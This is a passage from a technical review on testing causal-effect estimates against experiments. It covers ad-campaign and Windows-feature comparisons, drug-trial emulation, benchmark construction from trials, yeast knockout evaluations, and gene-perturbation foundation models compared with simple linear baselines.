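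Adjustment improved on the raw comparison of exposed and unexposed users in roughly four-fifths of cases. But the doubly robust estimate differed significantly from the experiment's in 75% of 1,673 comparisons (many experiments measured several outcomes). Gordon and colleagues looked for campaign characteristics associated with smaller errors. Matching had smaller errors in campaigns where the models better predicted who would see the ad, but the doubly robust method did not. The accuracy of outcome predictions had no consistent relationship with the error. Gordon and colleagues believe the problem lies more in the data than in the models, because the ad auctions use information that Facebook doesn't store.

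That comparison is between campaigns, however, and an outcome may be easier to predict in one campaign than in another for reasons unrelated to the model's quality. A better test keeps the data fixed and changes the model. *Reevaluating Causal Estimation Methods with Data from a Product Release* (Young and Dillon, 2026) does this using data on a new Windows feature. In December 2022, Microsoft switched the feature on for a random subset of devices whose users had not chosen it. Other users could switch it on themselves, and 4.5% of the devices in the observational sample had it on. The randomized and observational samples each had more than 430,000 devices, with similar characteristics.

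The feature raised one outcome, a general measure of the device's performance, by about 0.03 standard deviations. The raw comparison of adopters with non-adopters gave a clearly wrong estimate. After trimming, careful tuning and averaging over many fitted models, all five methods, including ordinary linear regression, had 95% intervals that contained the trial's estimate.

Young and Dillon then used different nuisance models in the same doubly robust formula. The best ones explained about 13% of the variance in the outcome and predicted adoption with an AUROC of 0.60. The worst, a barely tuned neural network, explained 3% to 4% and predicted adoption no better than chance, and its estimate was no better than the raw comparison. Between these extremes, better fit went with less bias, except for a random forest with default settings. It predicted better than the barely tuned network, but its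 unstable propensity scores produced an estimated effect of −55 on an outcome whose standard deviation is about 7.

Good fit made no such difference for the second outcome, a yes-or-no measure that the feature was meant to change. In the trial, the feature lowered its probability by 43 percentage points. Even the best observational estimate, a 54-point reduction, was far from the trial result and barely different from the raw comparison.

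Young and Dillon suspect a missing confounder, noting that the recorded characteristics hardly predicted this outcome among devices with the feature (an AUROC of 0.54). This is some evidence of one, but weak, because an outcome can also be hard to predict when it is mostly chance. Part of the gap may also come from a difference in treatment. The adopters had chosen the feature, and some may have been using it for months, whereas Microsoft had switched it on for the trial's users for two weeks.

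Together, the two outcomes explain the mixed findings about fit. A better model removes more of the bias due to recorded confounders but cannot reduce the rest. Tuning the models is well worthwhile if the records contain nearly all the important confounders, as they seem to for general performance. On Facebook, a large part of the bias apparently came from unrecorded confounders.

A common sensitivity analysis would have made the less accurate estimate look more robust here. It calculates how much of the remaining variation in both treatment and outcome a hidden confounder would have to explain to reduce the estimated effect to zero, assuming a correlation of 0.5 between the confounder's influences on the two. The result was 1.3% for general performance, where the estimate was right, and about 75% for the targeted outcome, where it was wrong by 11 points. The estimated effect on the targeted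 outcome was so large that few confounders could have accounted for all of it. That is reassuring for somebody who only needs to know whether the feature works, but not for somebody who needs to know how well it works.

### Emulating drug trials from insurance claims

In medicine, researchers more often reconstruct the whole trial from patient records than reuse its treated group. In this approach, called target trial emulation, they write down the trial's eligibility rules, treatments, starting point and outcome, then find patients in the records who fit. The largest program of this kind, RCT-DUPLICATE, emulated 32 drug trials using three American insurance claims databases. According to *Design Differences Explain Variation in Results Between Randomized Trials*, the team chose trials that mattered to regulators and whose main features could be measured in claims. The emulated trials were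 therefore relatively favorable cases.

Across the 32 trials, the emulated and actual effects had a correlation of 0.82. The correlation was 0.93 in the 16 trials that the team could emulate closely, although they drew that distinction only after seeing the results. These figures come from *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a review of 106 pairs of emulations and trials from 49 studies. The correlation was 0.58 across all 106 pairs and 0.83 across the 62 close emulations.

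A close emulation needs a reasonable match for the trial's comparison treatment and an outcome that the records capture reliably. Claims data can't reproduce several kinds of trial. When treatment starts in hospital, insurance claims don't show which drugs a patient received. When a drug takes a long time to work, the records show less of its effect, because many ordinary patients stop taking it early while trial participants tend to continue. A later analysis of 29 of the RCT-DUPLICATE trials by Heyard and colleagues found that three such differences explained much of the disagreement. Confounding therefore isn't always the reason for a gap between an emulation and a trial, because the two may have measured the effects of different treatments in different people. In cancer research, *Target trial emulation in oncology* reports that 9 of 21 emulations met both of its criteria for agreement.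 Those nine had reproduced a median of 80% of the trial's eligibility rules, compared with 52% for the others.

The rate of agreement depends on how agreement is defined. In the review by Wang and colleagues, 79% of pairs agreed in the sense that chance could explain the difference between the two results. Pairs can easily pass this test when both results are imprecise. Suppose a trial finds a hazard ratio of 0.80, meaning that the drug lowers the rate of an event by 20%, and the emulation finds 1.00, meaning no effect. If each has a standard error of 0.10 on the logarithmic scale, the difference is only 1.6 standard errors, so the pair counts as agreeing. On a stricter test, which required both results to support the same conclusion about statistical significance, 50% of pairs agreed.

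A correlation has a different weakness because it does not reflect errors that all the emulations share. If every emulated hazard ratio were 20% too low, the correlation between the logarithms would not change. Shared error was small in the review, where the emulated ratios were on average 3% lower than the trials', a difference consistent with chance. Emulated ratios based on claims data alone were 11% lower.

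The researchers in these studies could usually look up the trial's result before choosing their methods, and only 17 of the 49 studies had a public protocol. But RCT-DUPLICATE included some trials that were still running when the team selected them, according to *Assessing the replicability of RCTs in RWE emulations*. An older review by Hemkens and colleagues covered 16 comparisons in which the observational study came out before the trial, and found that the observational studies overestimated effects on mortality by about 31% on average. These were ordinary observational studies rather than emulations, so their worse record may be due to weaker designs as well as to the researchers not knowing the trial results in advance.

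These findings don't show whether better prediction would have brought the observational estimates closer to the trial results. Wang and colleagues examined how agreement between the two related to 21 features of the studies, including the type of database and the method of adjustment, but they did not include predictive fit.

### Right averages and right rankings

An observational estimate can get the size of an effect wrong and still rank people or treatments correctly, as the Windows data show. Young and Dillon used the trial to divide devices into groups that responded differently to the feature, then estimated the effect on the targeted outcome in each group from the observational data. These estimates ranked the groups in the same order as the trial. In the group with the largest effect, the feature lowered the outcome's probability by 46 percentage points in the trial and 56 in the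 observational estimate. In the group with the smallest effect, the reduction was 23 points in the trial and 41 in the observational estimate.

The bias therefore had the same direction in every group, but its size varied from about 10 points where the effect was largest to 19 where it was smallest. This made the groups look more alike than they were. Whether this matters depends on the decision. If Microsoft could give the feature to only one group, it would choose the same group using either set of estimates. If the feature were worth its cost only where it lowered the probability by at least 40 points, Microsoft would use the observational estimates to justify offering it even to the group where the true effect was 23 points.

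The job-training data show the reverse, a correct average effect but incorrect individual effects. Imbens and Xu estimated an effect for each trainee from his characteristics, once with the trial's controls and once with the untrimmed CPS men. The two averages nearly matched, but the individual estimates ranged from −$236 to $3,817 with the trial's controls and from −$5,667 to $7,102 with the CPS men, and the two sets bore little resemblance. More than a quarter of the trainees appeared to lose money from training. After trimming, the two sets roughly agreed, though the CPS-based estimates still varied too much.

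To see whether an advertiser could at least tell good Facebook campaigns from bad ones, Gordon and colleagues sorted the experiments into ten equal groups by their true lift. For actions early in the funnel, the doubly robust estimates mostly rose with the true lift, from a median of about 22% in the lowest groups to about 300% in the highest. For purchases and other late actions, the true median lift rose from about −1% to 29% over the lowest eight groups, while the median estimate varied between −7% and 29% with no clear trend. The estimates were clearly higher only in the top two groups. An advertiser relying on these estimates could have spotted a very effective campaign but would have struggled to distinguish a fairly good one from one that did nothing.

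### Choosing whom to treat with confounded data

Companies often want a model only to decide who should get an ad or a discount. Fernández-Loría and Provost (2025) argue in *Observational vs. Experimental Data When Making Automated Decisions Using Machine Learning* that confounded data can support these decisions well, and sometimes better than a small experiment. A decision to treat depends only on whether the estimated effect is above some threshold, so bias does harm only when it helps push the estimate to the wrong side of the threshold.

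For people with the same measured characteristics, they compare a biased estimate from a large observational dataset with an unbiased one from a smaller experiment. If both estimates are normally distributed, the observational one leads to fewer wrong decisions when

(true effect − average observational estimate) / (true effect − threshold) < 1 − √(variance ratio)

where the variance ratio is the variance of the observational estimate divided by that of the experimental one.

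Suppose an ad is worth showing if it raises the chance of a purchase by at least 1 point, and that it raises it by 3 points for one group of customers. If confounding lowers the average estimate to 2.5, the left side is 0.5/2 = 0.25, and the observational data are the better choice if their variance is less than 56% of the experiment's. If confounding lowers the average estimate to 0.5, which is below the threshold, the left side is 1.25 and the condition can never hold; more observational records would only make the wrong decision more certain. If confounding raises the average estimate to 5, the left side is −1, and the observational data are the better choice whenever they are at least as precise as the experimental data, because the error moves the estimate further from the threshold on the correct side.

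The same upward bias does harm in a group where the true effect is only half a point, because the company will now advertise to people whose response doesn't justify the cost. Confounding is therefore most useful when it exaggerates large effects more than small ones. If the company has a fixed budget and treats the people with the highest estimates, an equal error for everybody makes no difference, and bias matters only if it changes how people rank.

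Fernández-Loría and Provost work out one set of conditions under which accuracy on held-out observational data doesn't predict accuracy about the effects of interventions. In their model, each person has a hidden tendency to receive the treatment, and receives it if that tendency is above zero. Measured characteristics shift the tendency's average, and the rest of it is unrecorded. If the unrecorded part is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, treated and untreated people with the same measured characteristics differ in their hidden tendency by an average of 1.60 when half of them receive the treatment, and 1.95 when 90% do.

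Suppose a stronger hidden tendency goes with a better outcome even without treatment, as when an ad reaches people who were about to buy anyway. The comparison is then biased upwards, and more so for people with a 90% chance of treatment than for those with a 50% chance. If people with a stronger tendency also respond more to the treatment, the bias and the effect rise together, and the order is preserved. Below a 50% chance of treatment, the gap in the hidden tendency shrinks as the chance rises, so the order is guaranteed only if a stronger tendency goes with a worse outcome without treatment. In both cases, measured characteristics that make treatment more likely must not lower the effect in some other way. The derivation also assumes that the outcome and the effect depend linearly on the hidden tendency.

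The tendency is hidden, so the records can't confirm any of this. Fernández-Loría and Provost suggest checking whether the recorded characteristics follow the required pattern, and distrusting the model if they don't. They say that passing these checks doesn't guarantee a correct ranking.

These conditions can fail. Suppose an ad raises purchases by 3 points among new customers and by 1 point among regular customers, who mostly buy anyway. Regular customers who are about to buy visit the site more, so they see the ad more. If this inflates the estimate for regular customers by 5 points, and the estimate for new customers is inflated by only 1 point, the estimates are 6 points for regular customers and 4 for new ones. The company would then aim its ads at regular customers, even though the ads have a larger effect on new ones. Something like this may happen in practice. Gordon and colleagues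 found larger errors in campaigns aimed at people who had probably dealt with the advertiser before than in campaigns aimed at new prospects.

To see how often confounded data would be good enough, Fernández-Loría and Provost added hidden confounding of various sizes to 7,700 simulated datasets from the ACIC competition. They trained one model on 4,000 confounded records and another on an experiment with the same number of people. When confounding inflated the average effect by 50%, the experiment led to no better decisions in 22% of the datasets. When confounding canceled the average effect completely, that figure was 1%. Smaller experiments did worse. Experiments also lose some benefit while they run, because participants receive treatment at random instead of according to the best available model. When confounding overstated or understated the average effect by 50%, an experiment on 4,000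 people typically made up for this loss only if the company had about 120,000 more people to make decisions about. This result leaves out datasets where one option was better regardless of scale.

They also tested the idea on advertising data from Criteo. They started with a randomized experiment on nearly 14 million users and removed some of them to create confounding, which raised the raw estimate of the ad's average effect on website visits from 1.03 to 4.08 points. A model trained on the remaining 6.3 million users still overestimated the average effect, and a model trained on 50,000 users from the experiment estimated it more accurately. But when they used the 50,000 users to compare the two models' rankings, the model trained on confounded data generally identified more of the people the ad would persuade, except when the advertiser targeted only a small fraction of users.

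The circumstances favored the confounded model. It had about 126 times as much data, nearly everyone was likely to see the ad, and the recorded characteristics associated with seeing it were mostly associated with larger estimated effects too. Both models were causal forests, so the case doesn't show whether a better-fitting model would have reduced the bias. The same check of the rankings would also work in less favorable circumstances. An experiment too small to train a good model of individual effects can still be large enough to show which of two existing models chooses better.

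## Building a test from held-out interventions

To test how well a model predicts the effects of interventions, researchers withhold some experimental results from it and score its predictions against them. They choose which results to withhold and where to get the true effects, and both choices limit what a good score can show.

### What to hold back

Suppose a lab silences 100 genes, one at a time, in cells from one tissue and measures how the activity of the other genes changes. In the easiest test, the lab holds back a tenth of the cells from each experiment. A model could pass by memorizing the average response to each silenced gene, so passing would be no evidence that it can predict the effects of silencing a 101st gene. The same kind of split is much more useful in a drug trial, because doctors will give the same drug to new patients.

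The choice of held-out dose matters. Almost any smooth curve will predict well at a dose between two in the training data. But models that agree at weak doses can differ greatly at strong ones, like the two mechanisms that Nee and colleagues compared. If the training data contain only weak doses and someone plans to use strong ones, the test needs to include a strong dose.

The lab could instead hold back every cell in which any of 20 of the 100 genes was silenced, to test whether a model can predict the effects of an intervention that is absent from its training data. *Causal models and prediction in cell line perturbation experiments* points out that ordinary regressions can't extrapolate to a new drug. If a regression has one input column per drug, a new drug has no coefficient. A causal model can make predictions for a new drug, but it must be given the molecules the drug acts on directly.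 Success on the 20 genes is evidence about other genes like the 100 the lab chose to silence, but those 100 may not be typical.

A model trained on the effects of silencing gene A and gene B separately can predict the effect of silencing both by adding the two, without any data on pairs. If this sum is accurate for most pairs in the test, a model can score well without capturing any interactions. Kraus's test of heat and moisture together had this limitation. The informative pairs are the ones for which the sum is wrong.

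Testing in a new setting, such as another hospital, shows whether the mechanism itself carries over, but several things usually change at once, which makes a failure hard to explain. *Do-JEPA* (2026), a paper on world models that learn from video, includes a benchmark that separates some of these changes. In a simulator, a three-fingered robot pushes a block. Each case is a pair of runs that start from the same saved state and differ only in the robot's first command, so any difference in the block's movement is due to that command. In the training data, a visual feature correlates at about 0.9 with the command's effect. One test reverses this correlation without changing the physics, another uses heavier blocks, and a third does both. A model that relied on the visual feature would do well on new runs from the training setting and badly on the first test.

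The test with heavier blocks also makes the visual feature uninformative, so it doesn't isolate the change in physics. The benchmark leaves out pairs in which the block's movement differed by 0.5 to 2 mm, which makes it easier than a test on all pairs.

### Where the true effects come from

No source of true effects is realistic, complete and cheap all at once:

| Source | Realism | True effects available | Cost |
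|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator | Depends on the designer's knowledge | All, for every unit | Low |
| Real records with invented effects | Real characteristics, invented responses | All, for every unit | Low |
| Randomized trial | Real responses, often from selected people | Averages, with sampling error | Low if the data are public, otherwise high |
| Software system | Real but narrow | Outcomes under every setting, for every unit | Computing time |
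| Physical test rig | Real but simple | Those of any intervention the rig can carry out | One device, then low |
| Perturbation screen | Often the system of interest itself | Noisy effects, for the genes somebody chose | High |

Gentzel, Garant and Jensen (2019), in *The Case for Evaluating Causal Models Using Interventional Measures and Empirical Data*, argue that researchers should routinely score models on the effects of interventions in real systems, because that is what people want the models to predict. They surveyed 111 conference papers on learning causal models, published from 2014 to 2018. Of the 91 that reported an evaluation, only 5 used an interventional measure on data from a real system. Thirty used only synthetic data, and 22 used only observational measures, which cannot distinguish the two systems described earlier with a correlation of 0.8.

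Another 42 papers scored only whether an algorithm had drawn the right causal diagram. This score counts every wrong arrow equally, whether the effect it represents is large or negligible. In a simulation by Gentzel and colleagues, the number of wrong arrows was only weakly correlated with the error in predicting the results of interventions.

To show that better tests were feasible, researchers experimented on three software systems: a Postgres database, the Java Development Kit and a set of web requests. They could run the same database query under every configuration and observe each outcome, whereas nobody can observe all of a patient's outcomes under different treatments. For the Java experiment, they ran 473 projects under 16 combinations of settings, which took 35 days of processor time. To make observational data, they kept the result from only one configuration per query, chosen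 with a probability that depended on the query's features, much as a database administrator might choose it.

They also compared how three algorithms ranked on real data from three systems and on synthetic data. They made the synthetic data by fitting a causal model to each real system and sampling from it, which should have made the rankings more likely to agree. Some rankings agreed, but others, such as those for Postgres, differed substantially. The rankings also depended on which algorithm had produced the model used to generate the synthetic data. The comparison is small, but it shows that a ranking on synthetic data may not hold for the real system that the data imitate.

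Physical test rigs provide real measurements with more control than is possible in a hospital or a cell. In *The Causal Chambers*, Gamella, Peters and Bühlmann (2024) describe two they built: a wind tunnel with fans and barometers, and a light tunnel with a lamp, polarizing filters and sensors. A computer can set 21 of the wind tunnel's 32 variables and 32 of the light tunnel's 41, and collect up to millions of measurements a day. The team derived a causal diagram for each device from physics and checked it with randomized experiments.

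One study used linear regression to predict the reading of a light sensor in a real device, a tunnel fitted with a lamp and sensors. The model that used only the causes of the reading, the lamp's three color settings, was the most stable under interventions on various parts of the tunnel. Models with more inputs were more accurate on data like the training data, but less accurate when an intervention affected the additional inputs. For example, a second sensor helps to predict the first because both respond to the same lamp, but changing the second sensor's settings changes its reading without changing the light.

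Gamella and colleagues say that success in the chambers may not carry over to more complex systems. Their diagrams are also incomplete, since a missing arrow means only that they did not find an effect. Failure in the chambers is more informative than success. PCMCI+, a method for time series, did about as well as random guessing at recovering the wind tunnel's diagram, although it was designed for that kind of data. *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System* (2025) tested methods that try to recover a system's underlying causal variables from raw measurements, and most of them failed even on a simple synthetic version of the real system.

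### Making observational records from a trial

Thousands of randomized trials already exist, and an evaluator can turn one into observational data by discarding some of its participants. *How and Why to Use Experimental Data to Evaluate Methods* (Gentzel, Pruthi and Jensen, 2020) describes the procedure, which a few researchers had already used. For each participant, the evaluator draws a treatment at random, with a probability that depends on a recorded characteristic. The participant stays in the data only if the draw matches the treatment they received in the trial.

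Suppose the imaginary hospital ran a trial with 2,000 patients, 500 in each combination of severity and treatment. The evaluator keeps 80% of the severe treated patients and the mild untreated ones, and 20% of the others:

| Group | Patients in trial | Deaths in trial | Share kept | Patients kept | Deaths among those kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe, treated | 500 | 200 | 80% | 400 | 160 |
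| Severe, untreated | 500 | 250 | 20% | 100 | 50 |
| Mild, treated | 500 | 25 | 20% | 100 | 5 |
| Mild, untreated | 500 | 50 | 80% | 400 | 40 |

Among the 1,000 patients who remain, 33% of the treated and 18% of the untreated died, as in the hospital's original records. But the evaluator has the full trial, in which 22.5% of treated and 30% of untreated patients died, so the true effect of treatment is to lower mortality by 7.5 percentage points. A method that adjusts properly for severity should recover that effect. Deleting the severity column turns the same data into a test with a hidden confounder.

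The outcomes are all real, and only the confounding is artificial. Gentzel and colleagues prove that if the trial's two arms are equal in size, about half the participants remain, no matter how strong the confounding is. The effect on each individual is still unknown, as in any trial.

The discarded patients can serve as a test set. In this example, 12% of the treated and 42% of the untreated died, the reverse of the pattern in the training data. Because the evaluator chose the probabilities, they can weight these patients to resemble either the observational records or the full trial. When the patients are weighted to resemble the records, the treatment-only model has a Brier score of 0.184, better than the 0.190 of the model with no inputs. When they are weighted to resemble the trial, the treatment-only model scores 0.205, worse than the other model's 0.194.

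Keith, Feldman and colleagues (2023) showed in *RCT Rejection Sampling for Causal Estimation Evaluation* that this sampling can change the average effect when the trial's arms are unequal in size. Suppose only 30% of the 2,000 patients had received the drug. Applying the same percentages would keep 380 severe and 620 mild patients, although the trial had 1,000 of each. Since the drug helps severe patients more, the average effect in this milder group is 0.38 × (−10) + 0.62 × (−5) = −6.9 points. The trial's average is −7.5, so a method that adjusted perfectly would appear to be wrong by 0.6 points.

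Their correction keeps each patient with a probability proportional to

(desired chance of that treatment, given severity) / (share of the trial that received it)

In the example, this keeps all 300 severe treated patients, 75 of the 700 severe untreated, 75 of the 300 mild treated and 300 of the 700 mild untreated. Half the remaining patients are severe, as before, and 80% of the severe patients received the drug. In a simulation with 30% treated and a true effect of about 2.5, Keith and colleagues found that exact adjustment was off by 0.222 on average after the original procedure and by 0.009 after theirs. When the treated and untreated groups were the same size, both errors were below 0.01.

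They then applied the correction to a real experiment in which a search engine for academic papers randomized the order of two buttons. They used 4,379 observations from pages about physics and medicine papers and made the field of study a confounder. They gave the estimation methods only the words of each paper's title and abstract, which predict the field almost perfectly. The unadjusted comparison was off by 21% of the true effect on average. Exact adjustment for the field was still off by 12%, because the samples were small.

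Keith and colleagues estimated the effect using two kinds of prediction model, logistic regression and boosted trees. On held-out data, the two had almost the same average precision, a measure of how well a model ranks positive cases above negative ones. The scores were 0.59 and 0.60 for predicting the treatment, and they matched to two decimal places for predicting clicks in each treatment group. But the effect estimated from the predicted clicks was off by 146% with logistic regression and 24% with boosted trees. With inverse-propensity weighting, the errors were 47% and 14%. Average precision alone gave little reason to prefer the trees. It depends only on the order of the predictions, so it would not detect probabilities that were all too high or too low, which may be what went wrong.

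### A benchmark that favored neural networks

Gentzel and colleagues used their procedure in a larger comparison of seven estimation methods on 37 datasets. Most of the methods did about equally well on data from trials, software systems and simulators. The methods differed much more on datasets that combined real characteristics with invented outcomes. The researchers suspected that the confounding in their trial data was too simple because it depended on a single characteristic, but using two made little difference. They also suggest that the invented outcomes may be more complicated than those of real systems.

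Invented outcomes can favor one method, as a study of IHDP, the benchmark on which Shalit and colleagues tested CFR, shows. *Really Doing Great at Estimating CATE?* (Curth, Svensson and colleagues, 2021) investigated why TARNet, which is CFR without its penalty, had an average PEHE of 0.88 on IHDP when causal forests had 3.8. In IHDP, an untreated child's expected outcome is an exponential function of the child's characteristics, and a treated child's is a linear function. Forests predict by averaging over similar children in the training data, so they can't follow a steep exponential curve beyond those children. Causal forests also estimate the effect directly, which helps when the effect is simpler than the outcomes. In IHDP the effect is the difference between an exponential and a linear function, so it is no simpler than the outcomes.

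Curth and colleagues then changed the formula so that treatment added a linear amount to the exponential outcome. The causal forest became the best method throughout, and neural networks no longer had a clear advantage.

Averaging the results adds to the problem. IHDP consists of many randomly generated versions, and across 100 of them the standard deviation of the true effects ranged from 0.04 to 51.51. One version with an error of 30 adds as much to the average as 100 versions with an error of 0.3. The versions with the largest variation are also the least realistic, because in them the treatment severely harms some children, which doesn't fit the results of the original trial. In versions where the effects varied little, forests did better than neural networks.

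An evaluator could generate outcomes from a model fitted to real data, as RealCause does, instead of from hand-written formulas. But Curth and colleagues expect this to favor methods that resemble the fitted model. They recommend testing on several kinds of data and changing one part of a method at a time, for example by comparing two estimation strategies that both use forests.

### Predicting gene knockouts in yeast

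Biologists can delete yeast genes one at a time, which made some of the earliest large tests on real interventions possible. *Predicting causal effects in large-scale systems from observational data* (Maathuis, Colombo and colleagues, 2010) applied a method called IDA to 63 measurements of unmodified yeast, each covering 5,361 genes, and compared its predictions with experiments that had deleted 234 genes. IDA looks for causal diagrams that fit the correlations and calculates a lower bound on the size of each effect. Of IDA's 50 largest predicted effects, 33 were among the top 10% of measured effects. Lasso, a regression method that selects a few predictors for each gene, got 10 right, the related elastic net got 8, and random guessing would get about 5.

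Later studies used a larger dataset, published by Kemmeren and colleagues in 2014, which covers 6,170 genes and includes 1,479 knockouts, each of a different gene. *Causal inference using invariant prediction* (2015) introduced a method, ICP, that looks for relationships that remain the same in observational and interventional data. To predict one gene's effect on another, the paper withheld the first gene's knockout and any knockout of the second. *Causal Dantzig* (2017) introduced a similar method that allows for hidden confounders, and withheld a fifth of the knockouts at a time. The strongest predictions of both methods agreed very well with the withheld knockouts.

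Long and Ha (2021), in *Sample Selection Bias in Evaluation of Prediction Performance of Causal Models*, found that the scoring was flawed because the lab had knocked out genes it already suspected of regulating others. Suppose gene A regulates gene B, and a method detects that the two are related but can't identify the cause, so it predicts an effect in both directions. If the lab has knocked out only A, only the correct prediction is scored, and the method gets a perfect score even though half its predictions are wrong.

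This seems to have happened with ICP. Of its top ten predictions with a known answer, eight were correct, although only 6% of all tested pairs showed an effect. But ICP had usually ranked the reverse prediction about as highly, and the lab had done the reverse knockout for only one of the ten. When Long and Ha scored only pairs in which both genes had a knockout, every method did much worse and ICP came last. Causal Dantzig's lead over lasso depended on three correct predictions. *Causal Learning via Manifold Regularization* describes a test that avoids the problem by using 50 genes that all had knockouts.

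Seven of ICP's eight correct predictions are about genes that are close neighbors on a chromosome, such as YLL019C and YLL020C (yeast genes are named in order along the chromosome). Deleting one gene may have directly damaged the other, in which case the measured change would be real but would not show that the first gene regulates the second.

The result for IDA could also depend on selection. Only 234 of the 5,361 genes in the data had been deleted, so for about 96% of the scored pairs, nobody had deleted the second gene and measured the first. The published counts don't show how much of IDA's lead over lasso would remain in a fairer test.

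Long and Ha also ran simulations of the same size without any selection. When a gene's causes were strongly correlated with it, lasso found them every time and the causal methods did worse. When a gene's effects were much more strongly correlated with it than its causes were, lasso never ranked a true cause at the top, and the causal methods did about as well as picking at random from the few genes lasso had selected. The weak results on yeast may therefore have as much to do with the amount of data as with the methods. The 1,479 knockouts give over 9 million scored pairs, but that number is misleading because each knockout is a single sample, and one that disrupts thousands of genes can supply many of the correct answers.

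### Related interventions and missed targets

Withholding an intervention is not enough if the training data contain a closely related one. *ELISL* predicts synthetic lethality, in which a cancer cell survives the loss of either of two genes but dies if it loses both. If the training data contain many lethal pairs that include gene A, a model can predict that a new pair of A and C is lethal without using any information about C. The *ELISL* evaluation therefore also includes a test in which neither gene in a test pair appears in any training pair. Similar leaks can occur between two doses of a drug, two drugs with the same target or two genes that work together, so an evaluator should withhold each such group as a whole.

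Interventions can also fail to work as intended. *Causal Dantzig* notes that knocking out a gene does not always succeed, and that the gene's measured activity may not fall to zero. Suppose silencing a gene lowers another gene's activity by 10 units, but the procedure works in only 60% of cells. The average over all treated cells then falls by 6 units, so a model that correctly predicted 10 appears to be wrong by 4. Drugs also act on molecules other than their intended target.

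One solution is to define the intervention as what the experimenter did, such as applying the silencing procedure, and to have models predict the result. Similarly, Gentzel and colleagues point out that a trial still gives a valid estimate of the effect of assigning a treatment even if some participants don't take it. The alternative, discarding cells in which the gene still looks active, can reintroduce confounding because cells in which the gene had little activity to begin with are more likely to be kept.

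*Comparison of interventional causal structure learning algorithms for gene regulatory network inference* lists several difficulties with single-cell data, including measurement noise, natural variation, and differences between cells in how well the silencing worked. These difficulties may help explain the results of *CausalBench* (2022), a benchmark with more than 400,000 interventional samples for methods that infer which genes regulate which. Methods that used interventional data did no better than methods that used only observational data, and methods based on causal theory did no better than the rest. Results on synthetic data had suggested otherwise. Approaches that researchers later developed specifically for the benchmark outperformed the older causal methods.

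The methods compared in *CausalBench* differ in more than the data they use, so the results don't show that interventional training data are useless. A clearer test would be to train the same model with and without interventional data, on equal numbers of cells, and score both versions on the same withheld interventions.

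## Simple reference predictions and scores in gene-perturbation benchmarks

Most recent tests of this kind in cell biology use Perturb-seq, an experiment that turns a gene down or up in living cells and then measures the activity of thousands of other genes in each cell. Biologists turn genes down with CRISPR interference and up with CRISPR activation. Control cells receive a CRISPR guide that matches no gene. Cells receive guides largely at random, so the average difference from the controls estimates the effect of the intervention. Each cell's measurements are mostly zeros, so researchers usually average all the cells in which they changed the same gene and have a model predict that average.

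These data also let researchers test what a model can learn from observational data. Several groups have pretrained large networks, again called foundation models, on the gene activity of millions of unperturbed cells. They hope that a network that has learned how genes vary together will need only a little perturbation data to predict the effect of perturbing one of them.

### Seven deep models and four references

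*Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines* (Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders, 2025) compares five foundation models (scGPT, scFoundation, scBERT, Geneformer and UCE) and two other deep networks (GEARS and CPA) with reference predictions. These are deliberately simple predictions that a model must beat to show it has learned something.

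They began with pairs of genes, using an experiment by Norman and colleagues that had activated 100 single genes and 124 pairs in K562, a line of leukemia cells. The models trained on all the single genes and half of the pairs, then predicted the other 62 pairs. The team repeated this with five random splits. One reference predicted no change from the controls. The other, the additive reference, added the two single effects together:

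predicted activity after A and B = activity after A + activity after B − activity in controls

The error was the distance between predicted and measured activity over the 1,000 most active genes. All seven models had substantially larger errors than the additive reference. The result was the same for correlations and for the genes that changed most.

A harder test is to predict interactions, which are responses to a pair of perturbations that differ from the sum of their single effects. The data contained 5,035 interactions among 124,000 combinations of a pair and a measured gene. The team checked whether interactions occurred where each model's prediction differed most from the sum. The no-change reference differs most from the sum where that sum is largest, so using it amounts to guessing that strong effects won't fully add up. None of the models found interactions better than this reference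 did.

The models mostly predicted interactions in which the joint effect is weaker than the sum of the separate effects. They rarely predicted that two genes would reinforce each other, and were seldom right when they did. For most measured genes, the predictions of scGPT, UCE and scBERT did not vary between perturbations, and those of GEARS and scFoundation varied much less than the real responses.

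Careless use of the models is unlikely to explain this. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues asked the developers to review their code. They also gave UCE and scBERT the true measured activity of the switched genes, which could only have helped.

The second task was to predict the effect of silencing a gene absent from the perturbation data used for training. It used two datasets by Replogle and colleagues, one in K562 and one in another human cell line called RPE1, and a smaller K562 dataset by Adamson and colleagues. One reference was the training mean, the average activity across all training perturbations, which gives the same prediction for every gene. The other was a linear model:

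Y ≈ G W Pᵀ + b

Each measured gene has a vector of 10 numbers (a row of G), and so does each silenced gene (a row of P). W is a 10-by-10 matrix fitted to the training data, and b is the training mean. G summarizes the main patterns in the training data, and each silenced gene's row of P is copied from its row of G. The model can therefore predict the effects of silencing a new gene, on the assumption that genes whose activity varies together also have similar effects when silenced.

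None of the deep models consistently beat the linear model, or even b alone. This test left out CPA, which cannot handle new genes, and scFoundation, which needed genes that most of the data lacked. Wong, Hill and Moccia (2025) discovered in *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness* that the widely shared file of the Adamson data, one of the three datasets, labeled some perturbed cells as controls. On the other two datasets, which are larger, the deep models still did not consistently beat either the linear model or b.

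### What pretraining on unperturbed cells added

A pretrained model might have learned something useful about genes but be bad at turning it into predictions. To check, Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues used the gene vectors learned by scGPT and scFoundation as G in the linear model. With either set of vectors, the linear model beat the training mean, and with scGPT's it did at least as well as scGPT itself. But it did not consistently beat the linear model whose vectors came from the training data alone, so pretraining on millions of unperturbed cells had added little.

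They also took P from a different perturbation dataset, using Replogle's K562 data for the tests on the Adamson and RPE1 data, and the RPE1 data for the test on Replogle's K562 data. This version consistently beat everything else, and it was most accurate for the genes that behaved most alike in K562 and RPE1.

This comparison bears most directly on whether observational data can teach a model about interventions, and it clearly favors interventional data, but the winning model had an unfair advantage. A held-out gene has a vector in the other dataset only if that gene was silenced there. The winning model therefore had the result of the same intervention from another experiment (for the Adamson data, even in the same cell line), while the others had only interventions on other genes. A fairer comparison would pretrain one model on unperturbed cells and another on perturbed cells, excluding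 the held-out genes' perturbations from both.

Later work found more value in some of the pretrained vectors. *Foundation Models Improve Perturbation Response Prediction* (Cole, Huizing and colleagues, 2026) compared more than 600 models, most of which used a nearest-neighbor method. The method predicts the effect of silencing a gene by averaging the measured responses to silencing the training genes with the most similar vectors. On the small Norman dataset, pretraining again showed no clear benefit. But on a larger dataset, with about 2,000 silenced genes in each of four cell lines, scGPT's vectors clearly beat those from a standard compression of the control cells' data. Larger versions of AIDO.Cell, another model of gene activity, did better than smaller ones.

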